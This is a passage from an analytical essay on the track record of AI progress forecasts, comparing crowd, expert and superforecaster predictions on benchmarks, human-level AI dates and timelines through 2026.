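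The most detailed check comes from Open Philanthropy (2023), which in 2019 had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress. Between 25 and 100 people forecast each question, competing for prize money. By June 2023, 69 questions had resolved. Open Philanthropy checked where each result fell in the crowd's forecast distribution when the question closed. If a crowd's forecasts are not systematically too high or too low, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles of that distribution.

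Over all 69 questions, the results were consistent with no lean at all. Separating the questions by subject gave a different picture.

| Subject | Example | How the crowd erred |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers | Expected too much |
| Research output | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Expected too much |
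| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too much, possibly by chance |

The analyst who calculated the results was wary of concluding from them that AI's abilities were growing faster than people expected while its influence on the world lagged behind. The top supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and some don't have the chips that AI developers use. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast the field is growing. Only the benchmark questions were directly about what AI could do, and on those the crowd erred in the same direction as the Hypermind forecasters.

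The mix of questions may also explain why a July 2021 review of 64 resolved questions found weak evidence that the crowd was too optimistic. A collection with many questions about computing power and paper counts would produce that result even if the crowd was underestimating progress on benchmarks. Most of the 69 questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after them, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the crowd has been since.

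Metaculus has been less accurate on AI than on other subjects. Open Philanthropy graded Metaculus forecasts with a logarithmic score, which compares the probability a forecast placed near the actual result with the probability a flat spread over the permitted range would have placed there. A score of zero means the forecast did no better than the flat spread, and higher is better. The crowd averaged 0.70 on the AI questions and 2.17 on all of the site's numerical questions. On about 30% of the AI questions, it did no better than the flat spread.

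Two later reviews, which Open Philanthropy summarises, both found that the Metaculus crowd was less accurate on AI questions than on the site's questions overall. The first, from March 2023, compared Brier scores using a selection of AI questions. Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 152 AI questions that had resolved, in which the crowd did slightly better than in the first review and clearly better than chance.

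AI may be a harder subject to predict. The score also depends on the range of answers the question's writer allows. If a question allows any answer from 0 to 1,000 but everyone knows the result will be near 50, even a mediocre forecast will easily beat the flat spread. A gap between subjects can therefore come from how people wrote the questions, and we can't conclude from the 0.70 that anyone else would have done better.

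Forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, and questions with more forecasters did not get more accurate forecasts. Who took part may have mattered more than either. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a separate set of AI questions for a group of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Their average score on the 11 numerical questions that had resolved was 1.77, and their forecasts showed no bias in either direction. The sample is small and the questions may have been easier, but the result fits the XPT, in which people who followed AI closely beat generalists on AI questions.

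### Ranges that were too narrow

In November 2024 the machine-learning researcher Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, invited his readers to answer about 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He had noticed that people with confident opinions about AI's future would have been just as confident, and completely wrong, five years earlier. Half of the questions asked for a probability, and half asked for a range the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. The questions include whether people will be able to buy a robot that does the laundry and how much the leading AI companies will be worth.

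Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, analysed the answers three months later, before any of them could be graded, and could already see that his readers' ranges were far too narrow. This can be clear before the outcome is known, because two ranges that don't overlap can't both be right. If four of ten readers expect a score between 10% and 30%, and the other six expect one between 40% and 80%, at most six of the ten ranges can include the result. If that happens on question after question, the readers can't be right 90% of the time, as they said they would be.

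The AI Digest respondents did much better. Across the five benchmarks, their 80% ranges included the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. But ranges were optional, and fewer than half of those who answered each question gave one. Those who did probably think harder about uncertainty than Carlini's average reader. The respondents also forecast only one year ahead, while Carlini's readers forecast two to five years ahead, long enough for small disagreements about the pace of progress to grow into large ones.

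### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's next survey closed on 25 January 2026 and resolves at the end of the year. Until then, the closest thing to an interim result is the record of Cotra, who published forecasts for 2026 the same month.

Cotra expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by December, up from just under five hours. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this a little in case progress had sped up, but about a month later *I underestimated AI capabilities again* said the forecast was too low. The revenue forecast of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together also looks low, since the first two had passed $100 billion by July. The forecast of about 80% on FrontierMath looks low too, since AI had scored higher than that by September. When Cotra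 made these predictions, several respected colleagues said they were probably too optimistic.

Cotra also listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by 13 August AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, it was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, but Cotra thought it had met the spirit of another by producing mathematics worthy of a top journal, even if it might not yet be able to write the paper.

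Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. The list only partly supports this. The forecasts implied that AI would achieve about four of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, so two or three by mid-August is roughly on schedule. Progress seems faster than expected mainly because of mathematics.

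## Researchers' dates for human-level AI

AI researchers' best-known forecasts are their dates for human-level AI, and most of those dates are still decades away. A few are old enough to check. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. A minority said 20 years or less and were wrong. Most said 50 years or more, and those who said 50 were also too early, though perhaps not by much. *Forecasting AI Progress* counted 19 surveys of this kind by 2022.

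### Who answers, and what AI has to do

The dates depend heavily on who is asked. In 2006, 123 people at a conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary estimated when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and 41% answered "never". Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave AI an even chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

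Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, shows the same effect on a smaller scale. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 answers. The largest group of respondents was 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI, and their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. The median was 2048 among people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of a Greek professional association and the 29 people who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The overall median was 2040, the same as the AGI group's.

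The computer scientist Toby Walsh criticised this mix in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), arguing that only those 29 were leading experts. He expected specialists who weren't working on AGI to be more cautious, and they were when he surveyed them using the same definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the medians as 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

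| Survey | Respondents | What AI must be able to do | Date for a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 45 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 |
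| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | 1,580 | As in 2016 | Unpublished as of October 2025 | |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Expert panel | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Superforecasters on the panel | As for LEAP experts | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |

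The choice of respondents seems to affect the dates more than the definition of human-level AI does, even though the definition should matter a great deal. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave nearly the same date as researchers had in 2016, although the 2019 survey used a less demanding standard than ESPAI's. Walsh's AI experts also gave 2061, for a standard that covered only most professions.

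LEAP's experts gave a later date than ESPAI's 2023 respondents, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. They also had three more years of rapid progress to consider. One reason may be that LEAP's experts had to predict when most panelists would agree that AGI exists as a commercial product, while ESPAI's respondents only had to say when it would be feasible.

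The LEAP dates also look earlier than they are. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. The date of 2050 assumes that it does. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% gives only a 40% chance by 2050. On the same assumption the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which is 60% overall. A straight line between these points reaches 50% in about 2057. (Medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly, so this is approximate.)

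### Experts, amateurs and the 25-year rule

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts. In both groups, the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead. Müller and Bostrom, citing a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and a third author, note that predictions cluster around 25 years ahead regardless of when people are asked.

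Walsh's survey suggests that experts and amateurs do differ. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the amateurs' median date was 2039, more than 20 years before the experts'. Walsh's comparison is fairer than Armstrong and Sotala's, which used predictions that people had volunteered over many years and about differing ideas of AI. However, Walsh's amateurs had just been reading an online article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players, and this may have made them unusually optimistic.

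The table gives the 25-year rule mixed support. Three of the waits are between 24 and 27 years, although the surveys span more than a decade. But ESPAI's date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. If researchers always put human-level AI a fixed number of years away, it would have moved six years later.

### What can be checked now

Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so there will be at most one result for judging these forecasts. If it arrived in 2032, a forecast with a median of 2047 wouldn't be simply wrong, because the forecast gives some chance to every earlier year.

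Some of the early dates have passed without human-level AI, but this is very weak evidence about the forecasts' accuracy. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance by 2022, and ESPAI's 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance within nine years, or by 2025. Someone who had given a 1% chance by 2025 would have assigned 99% to the actual outcome instead of 90%, so the evidence favours that person by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

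The consistency of the answers is easier to check. The 2019 survey discarded 12 sets of answers because the probabilities didn't rise over time, although an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later date. Most respondents avoided that mistake, but the group's answers conflict in other ways. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Citation counts and seniority made no clear difference. If researchers were drawing on good technical evidence about the date, experience would probably matter more than where they went to university.

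Many respondents didn't realise how much they disagreed. In 2016 more than half thought their own date differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, and in 2023 the figure was still 44%.

Revisions are another test of researchers' forecasting. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something new, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of a revision, since they could have made it already. A single large revision, such as ESPAI's 13-year shift around ChatGPT's release, doesn't prove that the forecasting was bad. But most people could have foreseen ChatGPT from earlier language models, so it should not have surprised specialists that much unless they had previously given the date of human-level AI little thought.

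The 2019 team also wrote to everyone who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 people's answers across the two surveys. The combined date for HLMI among these 49 moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift can't come from a different mix of respondents, but it could be chance because the group is so small.

Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks could change without changing their date for human-level AI. In 2016, they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019, a new sample of researchers put the same 50% chance at 2034, but the date for human-level AI stayed at about 2060. Researchers may have thought other tasks would hold AI back, or they may not have connected the two questions.

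### How the question changes the date

ESPAI's two forms of question produced different answers for HLMI, as they did for the narrower tasks. In 2016, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40. Those who were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years should therefore have said about 50%, but their median was 30%.

A separate set of respondents answered questions about occupations instead of tasks. They first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then predicted when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. The table below gives the median answers before curve-fitting, from AI Impacts for 2016 and Adamczewski for 2023.

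| Question | All tasks, 2016 | All occupations, 2016 | All tasks, 2023 | All occupations, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |

Respondents in 2016 thought machines were a thousand times more likely to be able to do every task within 20 years than to be able to do every occupation. But a job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every job, and the predicted date for occupations shouldn't be later than the one for tasks. The respondents even expected the job of AI researcher to take 50 years to automate, ten years longer than all tasks.

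AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to questions about tasks or occupations, so the groups should have held much the same beliefs. Fitting and averaging the 2023 answers gave dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. In 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests several explanations for the later dates given for occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Thinking about real jobs may also have reminded respondents of difficulties, or they may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations. Some may have answered when employers would actually replace people, despite being told to consider only what was feasible. If thinking about real jobs led to the later dates, those answers may be the more careful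 ones. But careful forecasts can still be wrong, as they were for MATH in 2021.

Researchers also still give earlier dates when they name a year than when they give probabilities. In 2023, those who named a year put a 50% chance of human-level AI 20 years away, while the median probability from those who gave probabilities reached 50% only at 40 years. Nobody knows which form produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore falls between the two groups' fitted dates, which were 17 and 34 years away.

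The organisers also estimate the timing less directly, by asking how long respondents have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. Someone who has seen a fifth of the distance covered in five years should expect the rest to take another 20. In 2023 the median of these calculations was 19 years. The method assumes that progress will continue at the same speed, though most respondents said it had been getting faster, and it covers only their own areas rather than all human work. The same survey has now produced estimates of 19, 24 and 93 years.

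Readers mostly hear about the 24-year forecast, which is for tasks rather than occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either forecast. Six of the seven gave only the one for tasks.

### Fitting curves and combining them

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of the answers but often misses the third. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who thought there was a 90% chance within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

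Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers, and the combined forecast changed surprisingly little. This is probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. ESPAI's answers about occupations are similarly lopsided: most people give very low probabilities for the next few decades, and a minority give high ones. AI Impacts uses the mean. Adamczewski prefers the median, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

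He also combined the questions about tasks and occupations, weighting them equally, because he considers them two ways of asking the same thing. With these changes, the same 2023 survey answers give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the published one.

Adamczewski would rather people quoted the range than any single year, and the respondents' disagreement is a good reason to do so. A quarter of them thought the chance of full automation by 2048 was below 1%, and another quarter thought it was above 60%, so no average would represent a shared opinion.

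Smaller choices of method affect the dates from the other surveys. The 2016 ESPAI date is 2057, 2058 or 2061 depending on the method. A gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who doubts that human-level AI will ever exist. Müller and Bostrom let people answer "never" but left those answers out of their averages. For the 90% date, 28 of the 170 respondents answered "never".

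### LEAP's "rapid progress" question

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

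But it had not asked for a probability. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of very fast progress, in which case 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and an 80% chance of slower progress, in which case 10% still will. The share she should expect is

0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

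The institute scores such answers by their squared error, so her best answer is 26%, even though she gives rapid progress only a 20% chance. Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but he expects a quarter of the panel to exaggerate it, so his best answer is 25%.

After readers objected, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, quotes the new wording. The correction describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show what the panelists meant by their answers. At least one superforecaster admitted giving a probability instead, and others probably did the same.

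The institute asked indirectly because it wanted to score the answers and pay for accuracy, and people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It also noted that its main findings were based on many other questions.

The same readers complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious and that panelists had no option for less progress. A member of the institute's team replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the level of the slow scenario. Still, starting the scale so high may have led panelists to expect more progress. The 2026 AGI question avoids the main confusion by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but the answer still depends partly on what panelists think of each other's judgement.

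### Shorter dates in late 2026

Specialist forecasters now give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post for the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

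Even this group had only recently adopted these dates. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The dates changed mainly because METR, which measures time horizons, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

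That relies heavily on one estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. Still, the acceleration is large compared with what people expected about a year earlier. In a pilot survey soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The median answer was 20% among eight people with experience of forecasting AI and 8% among ten superforecasters.

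The pilot also suggests why the groups disagreed. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median stayed at about 20%. The superforecasters' doubts had apparently been more about whether AI would become that capable so soon than about what would follow. But the pilot had so few participants that one or two people could have produced this pattern.

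Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has long been sceptical of such short timelines, still expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, seven years earlier than researchers' median for human-level AI in ESPAI's 2023 survey.

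ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which will be an early test of their forecasts against those of the AI Futures Project. If HLMI arrives by then, the evidence will favour the Project's forecasters by between 3.5 and 6.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the researchers by between about 1.4 and 2.6 to 1. ESPAI's definition, unlike the Project's, includes physical work and requires AI to be cheaper than people, so AI could meet one definition and not the other.

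### Whether near-term errors carry over

Todd found that AI experts' forecasts for the previous 18 months had mostly been too slow. If their dates for human-level AI are also too late, the size of the correction depends on how the error is measured. In September 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to reach 52% by June 2025, 45 months later. Minerva came within two points of that score after nine months, so the forecast was about three years too late, or about five times too slow. ESPAI's 2023 date for human-level AI was 2047, 24 years away. Subtracting three years gives 2044, while dividing the wait by five gives 2028.

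Researchers expected AI to take 29 years to solve a mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and it took 21 months, about 17 times less. If their date for HLMI were wrong by the same factor, HLMI would have arrived in early 2025. It didn't, so their date was not too late by that factor, but it may still be too late by a smaller one. If AI keeps reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, as Cotra judged it had in 2026, the LEAP experts' date of 2050 would move to between 2042 and 2044.

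ESPAI's definition of human-level AI (HLMI) requires machines to do every task, so its arrival date depends on the hardest one. If AI masters 99 of 100 tasks ten years earlier than predicted and the last one when predicted, HLMI still arrives when predicted. Progress in language and mathematics came earlier than researchers expected, but in 2016 they were too optimistic about robots and games. An AI that can prove theorems but can't wire a house doesn't meet the definition. Errors in near-term predictions matter more for LEAP's date, because its definition excludes physical work.

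Individual forecasters' track records are little help in judging whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the XPT, people who were more accurate about the next few years did not hold noticeably different views of AI's long-run risks from those who were less accurate. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmarks no better than those who expected it later.

Errors could also grow. If AI speeds up AI research, as METR's estimate suggests it has begun to do, dates that assume a steady pace will be too late by a growing margin. The 2023 ESPAI described the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. The median respondent thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But respondents gave only a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI, and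 many may have imagined AI taking over research only after it could do everything else.

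## What the cases have in common and why they differ

Every kind of forecaster underestimated progress on most benchmarks, but no group was always the most accurate. In the table, "too slow" means that people underestimated progress.

| Case | Forecasters | Reward for accuracy | How far ahead | Direction of error | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | Open contestants | Prize money | 9 months | Too slow on MATH and MMLU, close on two image and video tests | No rival group |
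| Forecasts for June 2023 | Steinhardt, Metaculus, Hypermind | Money at Hypermind, points at Metaculus | 10 to 12 months | Too slow on MMLU, mixed on MATH | Metaculus and Steinhardt, about level |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts, superforecasters | Prize money | 2 to 3 years | Too slow on all four AI outcomes | AI experts on AI, nobody over all 38 questions |
| ESPAI, 2016 | Published researchers | None | 5.5 years | Too slow on language, too fast on games and laundry | No rival group |
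| ESPAI, 2022 to 2024 | Published researchers | None | Up to 29 years | Far too slow on mathematics | No rival group |
| Metaculus tournament, scored in 2023 | 25 to 100 people per question | Prize money | Mostly up to 2 years | Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on computing power and paper counts | No rival group |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 421 people who follow AI | A place in the ranking | 1 year | Too slow on hacking and revenue, too fast on SWE-bench Verified and public concern | People with short and long timelines, about level |
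| LEAP, from 2025 | Experts, superforecasters, public | Prize money | 5 to 17 months | Too slow on benchmarks | Experts and superforecasters, about level |

Different kinds of forecaster answered the same questions about AI in only three cases: the forecasts for June 2023, the XPT and LEAP. Experts had a clear lead over superforecasters in the XPT but almost none in LEAP, so a good explanation of the results has to account for this difference.

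### Informal remarks and rewarded forecasts

Steinhardt's explanation was that he had first judged experts by casual conversations and later by written forecasts with money attached. Ezra Karger's experiment with 1,500 members of the public supports this explanation, since participants who could earn money for accuracy made better forecasts than those who couldn't.

Rewards can't explain the rankings in the XPT or LEAP, because both the experts and the superforecasters could win prizes. Paid forecasters also didn't do better across the cases. Samotsvety and the Hypermind contestants had money at stake, but their forecasts for MATH were much too low. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, presumed that prize money would produce more careful forecasts, but the crowd scored worse in the tournament than on Metaculus's numerical questions in general. The AI Digest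 respondents competed mainly for a place in a ranking, and their benchmark forecasts were among the best.

The comparison suggests that writing down a number matters more than being paid for it, though the groups answered different questions, so it doesn't show that money is useless. A researcher who calls the MATH benchmark hopeless in casual conversation has given no probability, and people will remember the remark mainly if it turns out to be wrong. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were unpaid and the survey took only about 12 minutes, but they gave numbers and were about right on how many tasks AI would manage.

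### Which experts took part

Survey respondents, tournament volunteers and laboratory staff could all be called AI experts, but long-range forecasts clearly depend on which group is asked. ESPAI's respondents expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem about 17 years later than LEAP's experts did. The XPT's experts, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, probably also expected faster progress than the typical researcher did, which would have made their benchmark forecasts more accurate.

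However, selection doesn't explain why LEAP's expert panel as a whole only matched superforecasters, since the panel's computer scientists were much more eminent than ESPAI's respondents. MATH's creators also misjudged their own benchmark.

Staff at AI labs are the hardest group to assess. LEAP included only about 27 of them, which may be too few to show whether they forecast differently from other experts. Company leaders have made public predictions, but they chose which ones to make. Nobody has yet scored a fair sample of forecasts from lab staff.

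Sarma and colleagues argue that AI researchers have domain expertise, superforecasters have forecasting expertise, and there is "no empirical basis" for weighting the two when predicting artificial general intelligence. They are right about general intelligence, since it hasn't arrived. But the XPT tested both kinds of expertise on the same questions, which gives some, though thin, evidence for weighting them when predicting benchmarks.

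### How recent the information was

The XPT's superforecasters first answered the MATH question as if Minerva didn't exist, while the AI experts apparently knew about it. LEAP's questions come with background information and the current best score. The best available explanation for why the two groups tied in LEAP but not in the XPT is that the experts' main advantage in 2022 was having read the latest papers, and LEAP gave most of that advantage to everyone.

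Other cases fit this pattern. AI Digest's respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 underestimated the FrontierMath score by about 30 points. For hacking and revenue, the survey's respondents started from outdated figures, and their forecasts were too low.

Hypermind's forecasts are the main evidence against this explanation. The site displayed current scores, yet in 2022 its forecasters expected a lower MMLU score than two existing models could have reached together. Recent news can also mislead people. Some who saw o3's jump on FrontierMath wrongly expected another one. LEAP's public participants had the same background information as everyone else but forecast less accurately, so people also need to know how to use it.

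### What people forecast

Whether forecasters expect too much or too little progress depends more on the subject of the question than on who they are. People underestimated AI progress on benchmarks and, in 2016, overestimated it in games and robotics. Prieto found that errors on benchmark questions differed from errors on both computing power and paper counts by too much to be chance. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far off, with results falling below the 10th percentile of its forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

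Whether a group predicts too much or too little progress therefore affects its ranking. A group that expects fast progress will be more accurate than a more cautious group on benchmarks and less accurate on subjects where little changes, as the XPT's results on AI and clean energy suggest.

The AI Digest crowd underestimated revenue by nearly half, so AI can move quickly in the real economy as well as on tests. It can also move slowly on software tasks, such as Angry Birds, which it still hadn't mastered in 2023. Large labs seem to have ignored that game, but they compete for the top scores on well-known benchmarks, so forecasts about those benchmarks are partly forecasts of how much effort the companies will make.

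### Why benchmark forecasts were too low

In 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* discussed whether AI experts can foresee progress. Experts had predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. But progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been surprisingly regular, as had AI's improvement in games and computer vision, so AI experts could use such trends in their predictions. To use a trend, though, a forecaster has to decide which improvements count as equal steps.

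When scores are low, the odds are a better measure than percentage points. The odds are the share of problems a system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by the same factor.

| Change in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 2.04 | 0.71 |
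| 10% to 20% | 0.111 | 0.250 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.111 | 0.136 | 1.23 | 0.20 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore almost as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as a rise from 10% to 12%. Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low because he overlooked this.

A simple model shows why log-odds might rise steadily. Suppose a system has ability *a*, a problem has difficulty *d*, and the chance that the system solves the problem is

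1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

The log-odds of solving it are then *a* − *d*. If ability rises by the same amount each year, so do the log-odds. The score follows an S-curve, rising slowly while nearly every problem is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest problems are left. (If the problems differ in difficulty, the curve is flatter but has much the same shape.)

On an imaginary benchmark, the best score was 5% last year and is 10% today. To forecast future scores, Ben adds five points a year, while Ana multiplies the odds by 2.11 a year, the factor by which they rose over the past year.

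| Years from now | Ben's forecast | Ana's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 30% | 69% |

If ability keeps rising steadily, Ben's forecast will be 39 points too low after four years, even though he and Ana agree about everything that has happened so far. A straight-line forecast can also be too high. Someone who first looks at this benchmark in the year its score rises from 33% to 51%, and adds 18 points a year, will forecast 105% three years later. But people design new benchmarks to be hard for existing systems, and contests tend to use new benchmarks. Forecasters therefore usually start at the bottom of the curve, where a straight line is too low.

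Using log-odds would not have made the most famous forecasts accurate, however. In 2021, a straight line through the MATH scores implied that models had to grow by a factor of 10²⁶ to match a student who disliked mathematics. The same scores in log-odds imply a factor of about 10¹⁰. That is much closer, but it is still a model about 20 million times larger than Minerva, which matched the student by using better training text and majority voting. Those methods could not have been predicted from either line.

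FrontierMath is similar. If the score had risen as much in log-odds over the next eight and a half months as it did in 2025, it would have reached about 67%. It actually reached 94%, a log-odds gain nearly three times as large. Poor arithmetic explains part of the forecasters' error, but progress also sped up, and most people had expected it to continue at the old pace or slow down.

### When the curve fails

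Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used S-curves in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* to predict three of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They fitted a straight line to the leading models' ratings over time, then an S-curve relating a model's rating to its benchmark score. When tested on older models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 points for leading scores, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve based on the date alone. Some of those tests predicted scores only two months ahead.

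Their forecasts were for January 2026, a few weeks after the survey's deadline.

| Benchmark | S-curve forecast | AI Digest median | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The S-curves and the crowd made nearly the same errors on the first two benchmarks. Some AI Digest respondents had forecast low Cybench scores because they thought companies would hide their models' hacking skills. The S-curve forecast did not account for secrecy and was still 16 points too low, so secrecy may not have been the main reason for the crowd's error. The RE-Bench forecast relied on tests in which nobody had tried very hard to get the models' best performance, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might be too low.

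Forecasting a benchmark with an S-curve that ends at 100% makes sense only if a good enough system could solve every problem, which is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function with a specific name that wasn't in the problem description, so most correct solutions would fail.

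That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. A system that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so 80.9% might have been close to the highest achievable score. Epoch AI had cited lower estimates, that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, and doubted that flaws explained why scores had stalled near 80%.

The score then jumped to 93.9% in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted 90% by around March, so their forecast looked too optimistic in January but fairly accurate a few months later. But no smooth curve describes a plateau followed by a jump, and it isn't clear what the jump reflects. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions from memory. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a test that would reject other correct answers.

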